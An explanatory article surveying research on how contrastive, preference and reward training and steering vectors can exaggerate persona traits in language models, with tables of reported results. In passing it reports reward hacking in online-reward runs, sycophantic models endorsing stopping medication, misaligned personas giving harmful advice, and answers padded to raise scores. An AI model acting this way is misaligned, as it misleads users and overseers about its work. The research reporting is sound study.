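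Rewarding a single quality may be enough to exaggerate it, even without opposite prompts. Yang and colleagues also tested a method in which a language model was given a few examples that dealt only with harmlessness, then compared two answers to the same prompt. The model trained this way kept apologising and saying that it wasn't sure how to help, even when a user mentioned having flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

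Opposite prompts also do not guarantee that the supposedly better answer is better, so the method in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) has the model score its own answers as well.

### Later methods

More recent work has used mutual information as both a reward and a measure. In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) added a loss like SAMI's to reinforcement learning for a small model with about a billion parameters. They took their principles from the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and used a penalty to limit drift in the model's internal representations. They use a lower bound on mutual information as a proxy for "constitutional adherence", but this bound measures only how reliably the principles can be identified from the model's reasoning. A model that kept naming its principles, as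 in the pumpkin pie recipe, could also score well.

In robotics, *ReSteer* (2026) found that mutual information between commands and actions can be high even when the robot responds to different commands with different wrong movements.

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses user profiles instead of principles. Its method, MIPO, has a model answer a question twice, first with the user's profile and then with no profile or someone else's. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the first answer.

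If the comparison answer comes from the model without a profile, perfectly optimised training would give each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y | profile) × [ p₀(y | profile) / p₀(y | no profile) ]^(1/β)

Nam and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the power is 10, which gives the tilt formula for image generators at a guidance strength of 11. In the earlier example of an unbounded ratio, where human outputs centred on 1, the model's outputs would centre on 11. Real training stops far short of this, usually after one pass through the data with very small adjustments.

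Nam and colleagues also retested SAMI on the same tasks. The table shows average win rates over three sets of questions with user profiles. A larger model from the same family scored the answers, and ties counted as wins. The rival answers were ones real users had preferred, except in one set, where GPT-4o wrote them. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the model's own answers, and "online reward" means reinforcement learning in which the mutual information is calculated from the model's probabilities as they change.

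| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuning | Online reward | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77% | 78% | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 84% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 45% | 36% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63% | 61% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 70% | 69% | 71% | 71% |

Fine-tuning helped much less than SAMI or MIPO in the smaller models, so most of their improvement came from the contrast between answers. The largest of these models already did well with a prompt and improved little. MIPO also raised Llama 1B's average score on mathematics and multiple-choice questions from 37.7% to 45.3%. A correct sum can't be exaggerated, so these methods must also make weak models follow their prompts more closely.

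The online reward did poorly, and Qwen 1.5B performed worse with it than with prompting alone. Nam and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model changes its probabilities to raise the reward without giving better answers. This fits the theoretical concern about observers that change along with the model, though they did not look for hidden markers directly. MIPO avoids the problem by calculating its reward from the fixed reference model.

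These tests couldn't detect overshoot either. The judge gave the top score to an answer that "sufficiently addresses" the user's preference, and had no lower score for an answer that overdid it. In a later test with Llama 3.3 70B, a rubric for a user who likes descriptive language reserved the top score for the most vivid writing.

One of the published examples looks like a mild caricature. According to the profile, the user likes answers that are considerate of people's dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health. The user asks why someone in a dialogue is "longing for a nice salad", and the trained Llama 3B suggests, under separate headings, that the speaker may follow a specific diet, have a cultural preference for salads or be trying to stay healthy. Most of this explanation comes from the profile, which was meant to shape how the model talks about food.

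Profiles that differ only slightly, such as "I like some description" and "I like a lot of description", would make a finer contrast set, but Nam and colleagues warn that the training signal may be too weak if profiles are too similar. Yang and colleagues made their pairs of answers very different because small models often mislabelled similar ones. They found that letting the model judge the pairs itself became a workable alternative with a 30-billion-parameter model. The coarse contrasts in these experiments may therefore partly reflect the limits of older models, and today's much stronger models could probably label finer differences.

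## Does training on preference pairs amplify traits?

MIPO uses the training step from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use far more widely than SAMI or RLCD. DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human ratings. Many variants have followed, but researchers still use the original loss, and it shows how training on pairs could exaggerate a trait.

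### The margin

As before, p is the new model, p₀ the reference model and β the strength of the anchoring. For each pair, DPO calculates

margin = β × ( log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

loss = log [1 + exp(−margin)]

Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made an answer. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.13, and at 5 it is 0.007. A pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1 / [1 + exp(margin)], which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore still influence it, but only a little.

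With β at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the chosen answer has become about 485 million times more likely relative to the rejected one. But if the chosen answer is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), each token only has to become about 10% more likely. As with SAMI, the loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely.

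Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the anchoring can fail when preferences are nearly certain. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the loss averaged over their votes is lowest at a margin of 1.39. If every rater prefers it, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model that minimises the loss never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of β. Few datasets contain many votes on the same pair, so even an 80% preference can look unanimous.

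The cause is again that log odds are unbounded. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% increases the log odds as much as raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Developers can stop training early to limit the damage. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also proposed a different loss, IPO, which pulls the margin towards a fixed value of 0.5 and penalises the model for exceeding it. This keeps the margin from growing without limit, but the fixed value isn't based on how strong a trait should be.

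### Pairs with and without a trait

Preference pairs come close to a distinguishability objective when developers generate them by prompting. Suppose a model writes the chosen answers with the instruction "be sarcastic" and the rejected ones without it. Let a(y) be the probability of an answer with the instruction and b(y) its probability without it. An ideal observer who sees both answers, and has to say which one came from the instruction, would give the right choice odds of

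[a(chosen) / b(chosen)] / [a(rejected) / b(rejected)]

DPO fits its margin to the logarithm of these odds. With unlimited data and perfect training, the new model's probabilities become proportional to

p₀(y) × [a(y) / b(y)]^(1/β)

The observer in RLCD learns the same unbounded ratio. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives a similar relationship in reverse, starting from a given target model and working out which rejected answers would lead DPO to it.

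The reference model often generates the rejected answers, in which case b equals p₀ and the formula becomes the one for image guidance, with a guidance strength of 1/β. In the earlier unbounded example, where the bell curves centre on 0 for default answers and 1 for answers with the trait, the trained model centres on 1 at β = 1, but on 10 at β = 0.1, a common setting.

Human preference data are much less like this. A rater can reject an answer for being too sarcastic, which makes it the losing answer in the pair. DPO also learns only from the answers in its dataset. If none of these is more sarcastic than the chosen answers, the loss never scores a more extreme one, and whether the model produces one depends on how it generalises. RLCD, by contrast, kept rewarding new answers that the model produced.

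The contrast between chosen and rejected answers can also disappear as training succeeds. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used human-approved answers as the chosen ones and, in each round, new answers from the previous round's model as the rejected ones. They proved that the objective reaches its optimum only when the model matches the target data, because the chosen and rejected answers are then indistinguishable.

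This guarantee covers where training can settle, but not whether it gets there. In the bell-curve example, a perfectly optimised round at β = 0.1 would move the model from 0 to 10, and the next would move it to −80. Real training takes much smaller steps. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) describes a further instability, in which the loss can reach a state where every model counts as optimal.

### Generations of models

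Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models learn from their predecessors' output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They trained a "seed" model on examples of a trait, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. The seven traits were:

- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
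- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- pessimism about Nvidia shares
- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to twelve prompts per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

With ordinary fine-tuning on chat answers, every generation normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text carried the trait forward. Amplification was rare and depended on small details. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per generation, the lucky trait grew, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth generation. With more data, the traits mostly held steady, and bliss persisted for 20 generations without growing. Roe and colleagues also repeated selected runs with new random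 seeds. The trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seed model.

In another set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents to roughly imitate how AI-written text enters the training data of later models. Only the traits of bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia made sense in this format. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. For bliss and misalignment in Qwen3-32B, it grew with 30 documents per generation but not with 50.

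DPO gave a very different result. Roe and colleagues tested it on four traits in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. They trained each generation to prefer the previous generation's answers over the initial model's, starting from the previous generation's weights. This imitates a company that keeps updating one model for users who always like the newest version best. The lucky trait grew in every run of the main experiment that used at least 80 pairs per generation. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all.

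The growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the initial model. With restarts, it appeared in only one configuration, which used a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased, and it stopped after the second generation.

### Contrast or accumulation?

Unlike restarted imitation, continual DPO contrasts answers and accumulates changes in a single model. Either difference could explain the growth. Separating them requires runs in which a model keeps imitating its own output without restarting, and the appendices to Roe and colleagues' paper contain some.

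| | Restart each generation | Continue from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Rare growth: 12 of 270 document runs | No growth in document runs; hopelessness in chat grew about as often as with restarts |
| DPO | Mostly no growth | Growth in most runs for lucky and bliss |

The hopelessness trait grew in 16 of 30 repeats without restarts and in 20 of 30 with them, as long as the seed model stayed the same. Accumulation alone therefore does not seem to amplify traits, and neither does contrast alone. But the evidence for continual imitation is fairly limited, because the document runs used one small model and the chat runs covered one trait.

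It makes sense mathematically that DPO amplifies traits when each generation continues from the last model. Training a model to imitate its own answers doesn't push it in any consistent direction, because on average those answers already match its probabilities. Continuing from the last model then only accumulates random errors. DPO against the initial model pushes the same way in every generation, so without restarts the changes add up.

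Updating the model that supplies the rejected answers doesn't stop the amplification. Roe and colleagues also took the rejected answers from the model two generations back, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. Both answers in a pair could now show the trait, but the newer model's answer usually showed slightly more of it, and no pair penalised an answer for showing too much.

The formula for perfectly optimised DPO predicts growth even with restarts. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. Even at 0.4, the formula predicts that each generation will end up 2.5 times as far from the default as the one before. But a generation in the main experiment received only 20 to 80 updates, probably far too few to approach that optimum. In light training like this, the number of updates in the same direction may matter more than β.

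A model can also meet this criterion for amplification without overshooting. The seed models in the DPO experiments started at about the initial model's level of the trait, so a rise of 15 points could still leave the trait weaker than in the seed examples. Some runs did reach an extreme level, which would be too much for almost any purpose.

### What the growth cost

Traits that grew through imitation usually made the answers incoherent. The luckiest chat model reached nearly the maximum score, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis. Hopeless models apologised over and over. Sycophancy was more worrying because the answers stayed fluent. Sycophantic models praised users for plans such as stopping their medication and never advised against them.

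Continual DPO did less damage. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth generation. One blissful answer included "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." and continued in the same clipped style. A coherence score can easily miss such mannerisms because each sentence makes sense.

Outputs at first became more varied, although the theory predicted they would become more alike. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. It rose as the lucky trait grew, so the model was expressing the trait in more ways. It fell sharply only in three runs that also lost coherence, all of which combined weak anchoring with at least 120 pairs per generation.

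### Training a character

*Character training* gives an AI assistant a lasting personality that doesn't depend on a prompt. AI companies use it but don't publish full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their method has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
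2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The smaller model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the smaller model to prefer the larger one's answers, with β at 0.1.
3. The smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on these texts completes the training.

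The eleven personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing (concerned with the good of humanity), loving and misaligned.

The second stage closely matches the case that theory identifies as risky. Its pairs contrast answers with and without the trait, the reference model writes the rejected answers, and β is low. If optimised perfectly, the model would end up ten times as far from its default as the larger model's answers are. Yet Maiya and colleagues report that their models express traits more realistically than models shaped by earlier methods, which often produced exaggerated personas.

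### Recognisable, but how strong?

The personas were recognisable. Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the persona behind an answer and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In one test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then had to say more. After all three training stages, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After DPO alone, it scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. These scores don't show how strongly a model expressed its persona, because telling eleven very different personas apart is a coarse test.

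Another test let the model choose between two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and a judge inferred the choice from the model's answer. Maiya and colleagues turned 25,000 such choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The scores were much more spread out after training. The three models' trait rankings also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87 for the loving persona.

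Elo scores here measure how consistently a model picks one trait over another, so the wider spread does not necessarily show exaggeration. A model that always chose "gentle" over "arrogant" would have a large gap between the two scores, even if its answers were only slightly gentle.

In the closest test of exaggeration, a judge saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the more coherent one, given the intended persona. The table shows how often the judge picked the fully trained model's answer. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it generates text.

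| Fully trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Maiya and colleagues suspect that Gemma did comparatively well with prompting because it exaggerated less than the other two models. If so, the judge was partly penalising exaggeration. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the chosen answers for training, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend human raters.

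The appendix on realism relies on anecdotes. It compares two replies to a user who has had enough of her husband. One came from an earlier study's version of GPT-4o, which had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and it suggested hiring a hitman. The misaligned Llama instead asked leading questions that nudged the user towards ending the marriage. Llama's reply is much more believable, but its constitution called for harmful advice that sounds "superficially plausible or helpful". GPT-4o had received no such instruction, so the example may show only that Llama followed its constitution.

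In other published answers, the trait is obvious. When a user asked the remorseful Llama to name five historical dinner guests, its answer contained five names, apologies throughout and then a request to try again. The persona was supposed to be "over-apologetic", so the answer shows the trait to the requested degree, though most users would find it excessive.

### What could have held the traits back

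In the second stage, Maiya and colleagues added two terms to the DPO loss. One penalises the model for drifting from the reference model at each token. The other, a *likelihood term*, rewards the model for making the chosen answers more probable, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The likelihood term is a matching objective, and it also discourages the model from widening the margin between chosen and rejected answers while both become less likely.

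The effect of the likelihood term depends on whether it is summed or averaged over the answer's tokens. The term has a weight of 0.1, while the DPO loss raises the chosen answer's log probability with a weight of β / [1 + exp(margin)], which starts at 0.05 and falls as training increases the margin. If both terms use the log probability of the whole answer, the likelihood term has more weight from the start. If the likelihood term is averaged per token, the DPO loss has more weight for a 200-token answer until the margin reaches about 5.3.

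The two answers in each pair differed in more than persona, because different models wrote them. Several of the untrained Llama's published answers are long numbered lists, while the trained versions reply in chatty paragraphs. If the chosen answers were also chatty paragraphs, the model could have gained much of its margin by dropping the lists, which would be another marker that is easy to produce.

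The last stage replaced contrast with imitation of the model's own reflections and conversations. Roe and colleagues found that such imitation usually maintains a trait without amplifying it. The fully trained models were also more coherent than the DPO-only versions, as we would expect if contrast had caused some exaggeration and imitation had softened it. But the last stage also added new text and more training, and the remorseful Llama apologised more after it. Maiya and colleagues didn't train versions without the drift penalty or the likelihood term, so we can't tell which ingredient mattered.

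### Side effects

Later work has checked these models with other judges. In the *EigenBench* (2025) method, a group of models judge one another's answers against a written constitution. The resulting scores supported the claim that character training had made Llama more loving.

*Side Effects of Character Training* applied the same method to Qwen 2.5 7B, with eleven trained personas and eleven constitutions. Training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by 156 Elo points on average, making the raw score about 2.5 times as high. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for "goodness", perhaps because the model had already received similar training. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score.

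The most surprising side effect was that the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained to be misaligned scored only 115 above it. Some of this may come from judges misreading irony. In one published example, the sarcastic model mocked a proposal to hide its abilities from city officials rather than endorsing it.

Prompted sarcasm had no such effect. The judges saw its hyperbole and mock enthusiasm as an obvious performance rather than real ill will. This is independent evidence that prompting can produce a more theatrical persona than training does. It also suggests that a less exaggerated persona isn't necessarily safer, since readers may take its hostility more seriously.

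The same study followed the loving model through training. Much of the gain came early in the DPO stage, and some intermediate versions scored at least as high as the final DPO version, so more contrastive training didn't steadily make the model more loving. Like the win rates for SAMI, though, these scores can't show overshoot.

### How far a trained trait spreads

A trait can also be excessive because it appears where nobody wanted it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character within one subject area. The characters also appeared in areas absent from training, such as car maintenance. The evil character was weaker than the other two. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed OpenAI model. It also cites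 studies in which openly describing a trait in the training prompts made it less likely to appear elsewhere.

Training can also change how strongly a model responds to personas in general. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, which most of the persona studies discussed earlier did not do. After training, the average effect of a persona on the answers ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, but differences by gender shrank in all three tasks.

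That stage of OLMo-3's training used imitation, so a matching objective can also make personas stronger. But stronger effects do not necessarily exceed the human level. Kang and colleagues' base models showed too little hostility between parties, so some strengthening could bring a model closer to that level.

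## What happens when a style or a user's profile is rewarded directly?

Developers can also train a style with reinforcement learning by rewarding each answer according to how well it matches the style. OpenAI did this for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality, and ChatGPT began to mention goblins.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

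The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", and the published part of those instructions doesn't mention creatures. Part of the difference may be because people who choose a nerdy personality ask more questions about fantasy games.

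OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so rescoring them with the creatures edited out would be a cleaner test.

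The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning, which taught later models the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

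OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

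Later experiments suggest why only some habits spread. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, researchers fine-tuned small models to mention goblins under one set of instructions, then counted how often they did so under others. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. When the models were trained with some other instructions, the habit was mostly limited to those instructions.

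The researchers repeated this with three other habits, for a total of 120 models. The further an instruction moved the model's internal activations from their default state, the less the habit spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Nerdy instructions describe an AI mentor, which may be fairly close to the default assistant. However, these models learned their habits by imitation, so the experiments can't show what a style reward favours.

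### Did the reward compare personalities?

OpenAI has not disclosed how it calculated the Nerdy reward. The reward may have measured how nerdy an answer was, or how easily an observer could tell it from answers by other personalities. Only the second would be a distinguishability objective, but either could favour mentions of goblins, since they are playful and also help identify the personality as Nerdy.

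The spread of the goblins doesn't settle the matter either, because a reward for being recognisable could have kept favouring them while they spread. If mentions double both with and without the Nerdy instructions, a goblin is still as strong a clue to an observer that the answer is Nerdy, and more Nerdy answers contain one.

The case shows that a reward can favour a marker of a style far too strongly, but it supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because OpenAI published no measurement of whether Nerdy answers became nerdier than their instructions called for. Overshoot is easier to recognise outside Nerdy, where a mention of goblins is rarely appropriate, for example in tax advice.

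### Answers that recite the user's profile

Rewards for personalised answers can cause a similar problem. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to adapt their answers to a user's profile. Their first reward came from a scoring model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. With this reward, the models began to mention profile facts for no good reason and to add notes about how well the answer suited the user.

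In one published example, a manager at a robotics company asks for hotel restaurants with healthy light meals and a "tech atmosphere" during an exhibition in Shanghai. The answer addresses her by name, mentions her Tesla and compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors she researches. It ends with a note that her background and preferences were fully considered.

An observer could easily pick this user's profile out of a thousand, but the reward didn't require the profile to be identifiable. The scoring model had learned from different answers to the same user, so forced personalisation can arise without a contrast between profiles. The choice of training pairs may have contributed, because Zhu and colleagues kept only pairs whose quality ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. One unnecessary reference would rarely change a rating that much,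 so the scoring model had little chance to learn to penalise such references.

Their remedy was a new scoring model that first writes a critique, then rates personalisation, helpfulness and naturalness from −5 to 5. The weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The instructions include these deductions:

| Fault | Rating affected | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores interests or a profession that matter | Personalisation | 1 |
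| Lists profile facts rigidly or forces a metaphor | Personalisation | 2 |
| Piles up irrelevant profile facts | Personalisation | 3 |
| Invents something the user did | Personalisation | 3 |
| Addresses the user by full name | Naturalness | 1 |
| Adds a comment meant to raise the score | Naturalness | 2 |

An answer can now lose points for too much personalisation as well as too little, but the penalties are uneven. Suppose a model loses three points for using irrelevant profile facts and one point for omitting relevant ones. It should then use a set of facts only if it is more than 75% sure they are relevant. This could make a model too reluctant to personalise, although the points for useful personalisation reduce that risk.

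The model also rewrote its answers in response to the critiques, and training used both versions. The rewritten hotel answer recommends two restaurants near the exhibition hall and leaves out the user's name, car and motors.

Zhu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for answer length. The original reward gave a win rate of 51.8%. The new scoring model raised it to 59.5%, and adding the rewrites raised it to 64.1%. Answers shrank from an average of 995 tokens to 409 without rewrites and 447 with them. They didn't report a count of forced references, and the shorter answers don't prove that these became rarer, because the new instructions also penalise long answers to simple questions.

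The win rates don't measure overshoot directly either. In the main comparison, the model trained with the original reward won 53.1% of the time, while the model given ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers won 38.5%. The judge preferred the model that had learned to force references, perhaps because its answers were better in other ways. Zhu and colleagues also warn that superficial cues can mislead the judge.

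Testing the scoring models before using them in training would have given little warning of the large difference between them. The original picked the better of two existing answers 78.7% of the time, and the new one 80.6%. The large difference appeared only when a model learned to write answers that would score well.

### Characters that must not contradict their description

Simulated people can also express a persona too weakly. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may become cheerful after a single exchange with a therapist. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by rewarding consistency. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play patients, students and chat partners. A larger Llama model checked each line separately for contradictions with the persona's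 description. The table shows the share of lines that passed this check.

| Role | Before training | Fine-tuning | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as the reward for chat partners, so the reward wasn't necessary there. But fine-tuning made patients less consistent. Its examples were dialogues written by three models, and these dialogues often contradicted the patients' personas.

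In principle, this reward neither encourages nor discourages exaggeration, because a mild line and a caricature both pass if they don't contradict the persona. The judge gave a perfect score to one published casual conversation in which a student called Anaís begins her remarks with phrases such as "As a social justice advocate" and "As a first-generation college student".

The judge's mistakes could encourage exaggeration. One patient persona, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and always attributes success to luck. The judge rejected a line in which Alex said that "one wrong move" could bring everything crashing down, although it fits the condition well. It accepted a later line in which Alex described having "just been lucky", which nearly repeats the persona's description. It also rejected a line in which Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings, admitted that he was afraid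 of being exposed.

A model trained on such verdicts could produce an Alex who keeps mentioning luck and a Henry who never opens up, even though people in therapy often do. These examples show how the judge scored lines, not how training changed the model. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes in a person's tone or views.

They did not check for exaggeration. After training, they tested consistency, general instruction-following and the quality of the conversations, but did not compare the simulated patients with real ones. Another model scored the trained patients at only 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% for the chat partners. This could mean that the patients had become too rigid, but they had not been scored before training.

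### Rewarding only correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is right. The reward doesn't depend on style, but the training can still weaken a persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B this way on school mathematics problems. The model's score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a role-play test, fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered it more, to 2.53.

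Oh and colleagues explain the effect with a formula that treats style and reasoning as separate. If p₀(s) is the share of the reference model's answers in style s, and μ(s) is the probability that an answer in that style is correct, the new share is proportional to

p₀(s) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ(s)]

This is the earlier tilt formula with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, averaged over all answers in the same style. Suppose a model is told to act like a kindergartener and uses a childlike voice 80% of the time and a plain one 20%. If it solves 30% of problems in the childlike voice and 60% in the plain one, training reduces the childlike share, but not below about 67%, however weak the penalty for drift.

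When training rewards correct answers, a style that improves accuracy becomes more common, while one that doesn't affect accuracy stays as common as it was. This reward could therefore strengthen a persona such as a pedantic mathematician who checks every step.

Oh and colleagues also compared two existing models, both told to act like a kindergartener while solving mathematics problems. A judge found Llama 3.1 8B more childlike in 50.2% of cases and Qwen3-32B, which had been trained with a correctness reward, in 33.0%. The rest were ties. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The less childlike answer may also be better for a user who mainly wants to understand the solution.

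To preserve personas, Oh and colleagues put a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt but still rewarded only correctness. The PersonaGym score rose to 3.41, higher than the original model's. They suggest that practice with many personas helps the model stay accurate without abandoning a persona's style. But the formula alone doesn't explain the rise, because it predicts that training will still favour the most accurate styles. The higher score shows that the persona is more consistent, but it may still be too strong or too weak.

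### One remark under different rewards

To compare the effects of these designs, suppose a model adds the mention of the user's Tesla to the hotel answer but leaves the recommendations unchanged.

| What the reward measures | Likely effect of the remark on the reward |
|---|---|
| How well an observer can pick out this user's profile from others | Rises until the observer is certain |
| Overall quality, as learned from pairs of answers | Rises if the scoring model treats profile facts as a good sign |
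| Quality, with deductions for forced personalisation | Falls |
| Whether the answer contradicts the profile | No change |
| Whether the recommendations are correct | No change |

Comparing profiles is not clearly the riskiest design, because the reward levels off. The quality score that Zhu and colleagues first used can keep rising, because the difference between two answers' scores represents log odds.

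Preference training could even discourage such remarks, with the original hotel answer as the rejected one and its rewritten version as the chosen one.

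## Does steering along a contrast overshoot?

Developers can also strengthen a trait without training, by changing a model's activations while it writes. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A *steering vector* is a list of the same length that points from the activations for text without the trait towards those for text with it. Steering uses the same kind of contrast as many rewards for being recognisable, but it doesn't reward the model, and developers can apply the vector as strongly as they like.

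### Making a steering vector

To make a vector for enthusiasm, a developer typically has a model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as "be enthusiastic" and "be flat". The average activation of the enthusiastic answers minus that of the flat ones gives the vector v. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steering then replaces an activation h with

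h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 2) for flat answers and (3, 3) for enthusiastic ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 1). At a strength of 1, steering moves a typical flat answer to (3, 3), the enthusiastic average. At a strength of 3, it moves the same answer to (7, 5), three times as far from the flat average as a typical enthusiastic answer. If the prompt already asks for enthusiasm, the answer starts near (3, 3), and a strength of 1 moves it to about (5, 4), about twice as far from the flat average as a typical enthusiastic answer.

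According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), v is also the direction that best tells the two kinds of answer apart when the activations form two equally large, round clusters. Round clusters are equally wide in every direction, so they are easiest to tell apart along the line joining their centres, where the centres are furthest apart.

If both clusters in the example have a standard deviation of 1, an ideal observer gives the steered answer a 92% probability of being enthusiastic at a strength of 1, and 99.94% at a strength of 2. A reward based on that probability could barely increase any further. Steering, like the unbounded likelihood ratio, has no such limit, and each further unit of strength moves the answer by the same distance.

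In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the method and called the resulting vectors *persona vectors*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer only has to describe the trait in ordinary language. Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism this way in *Persona Vectors in Games*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.

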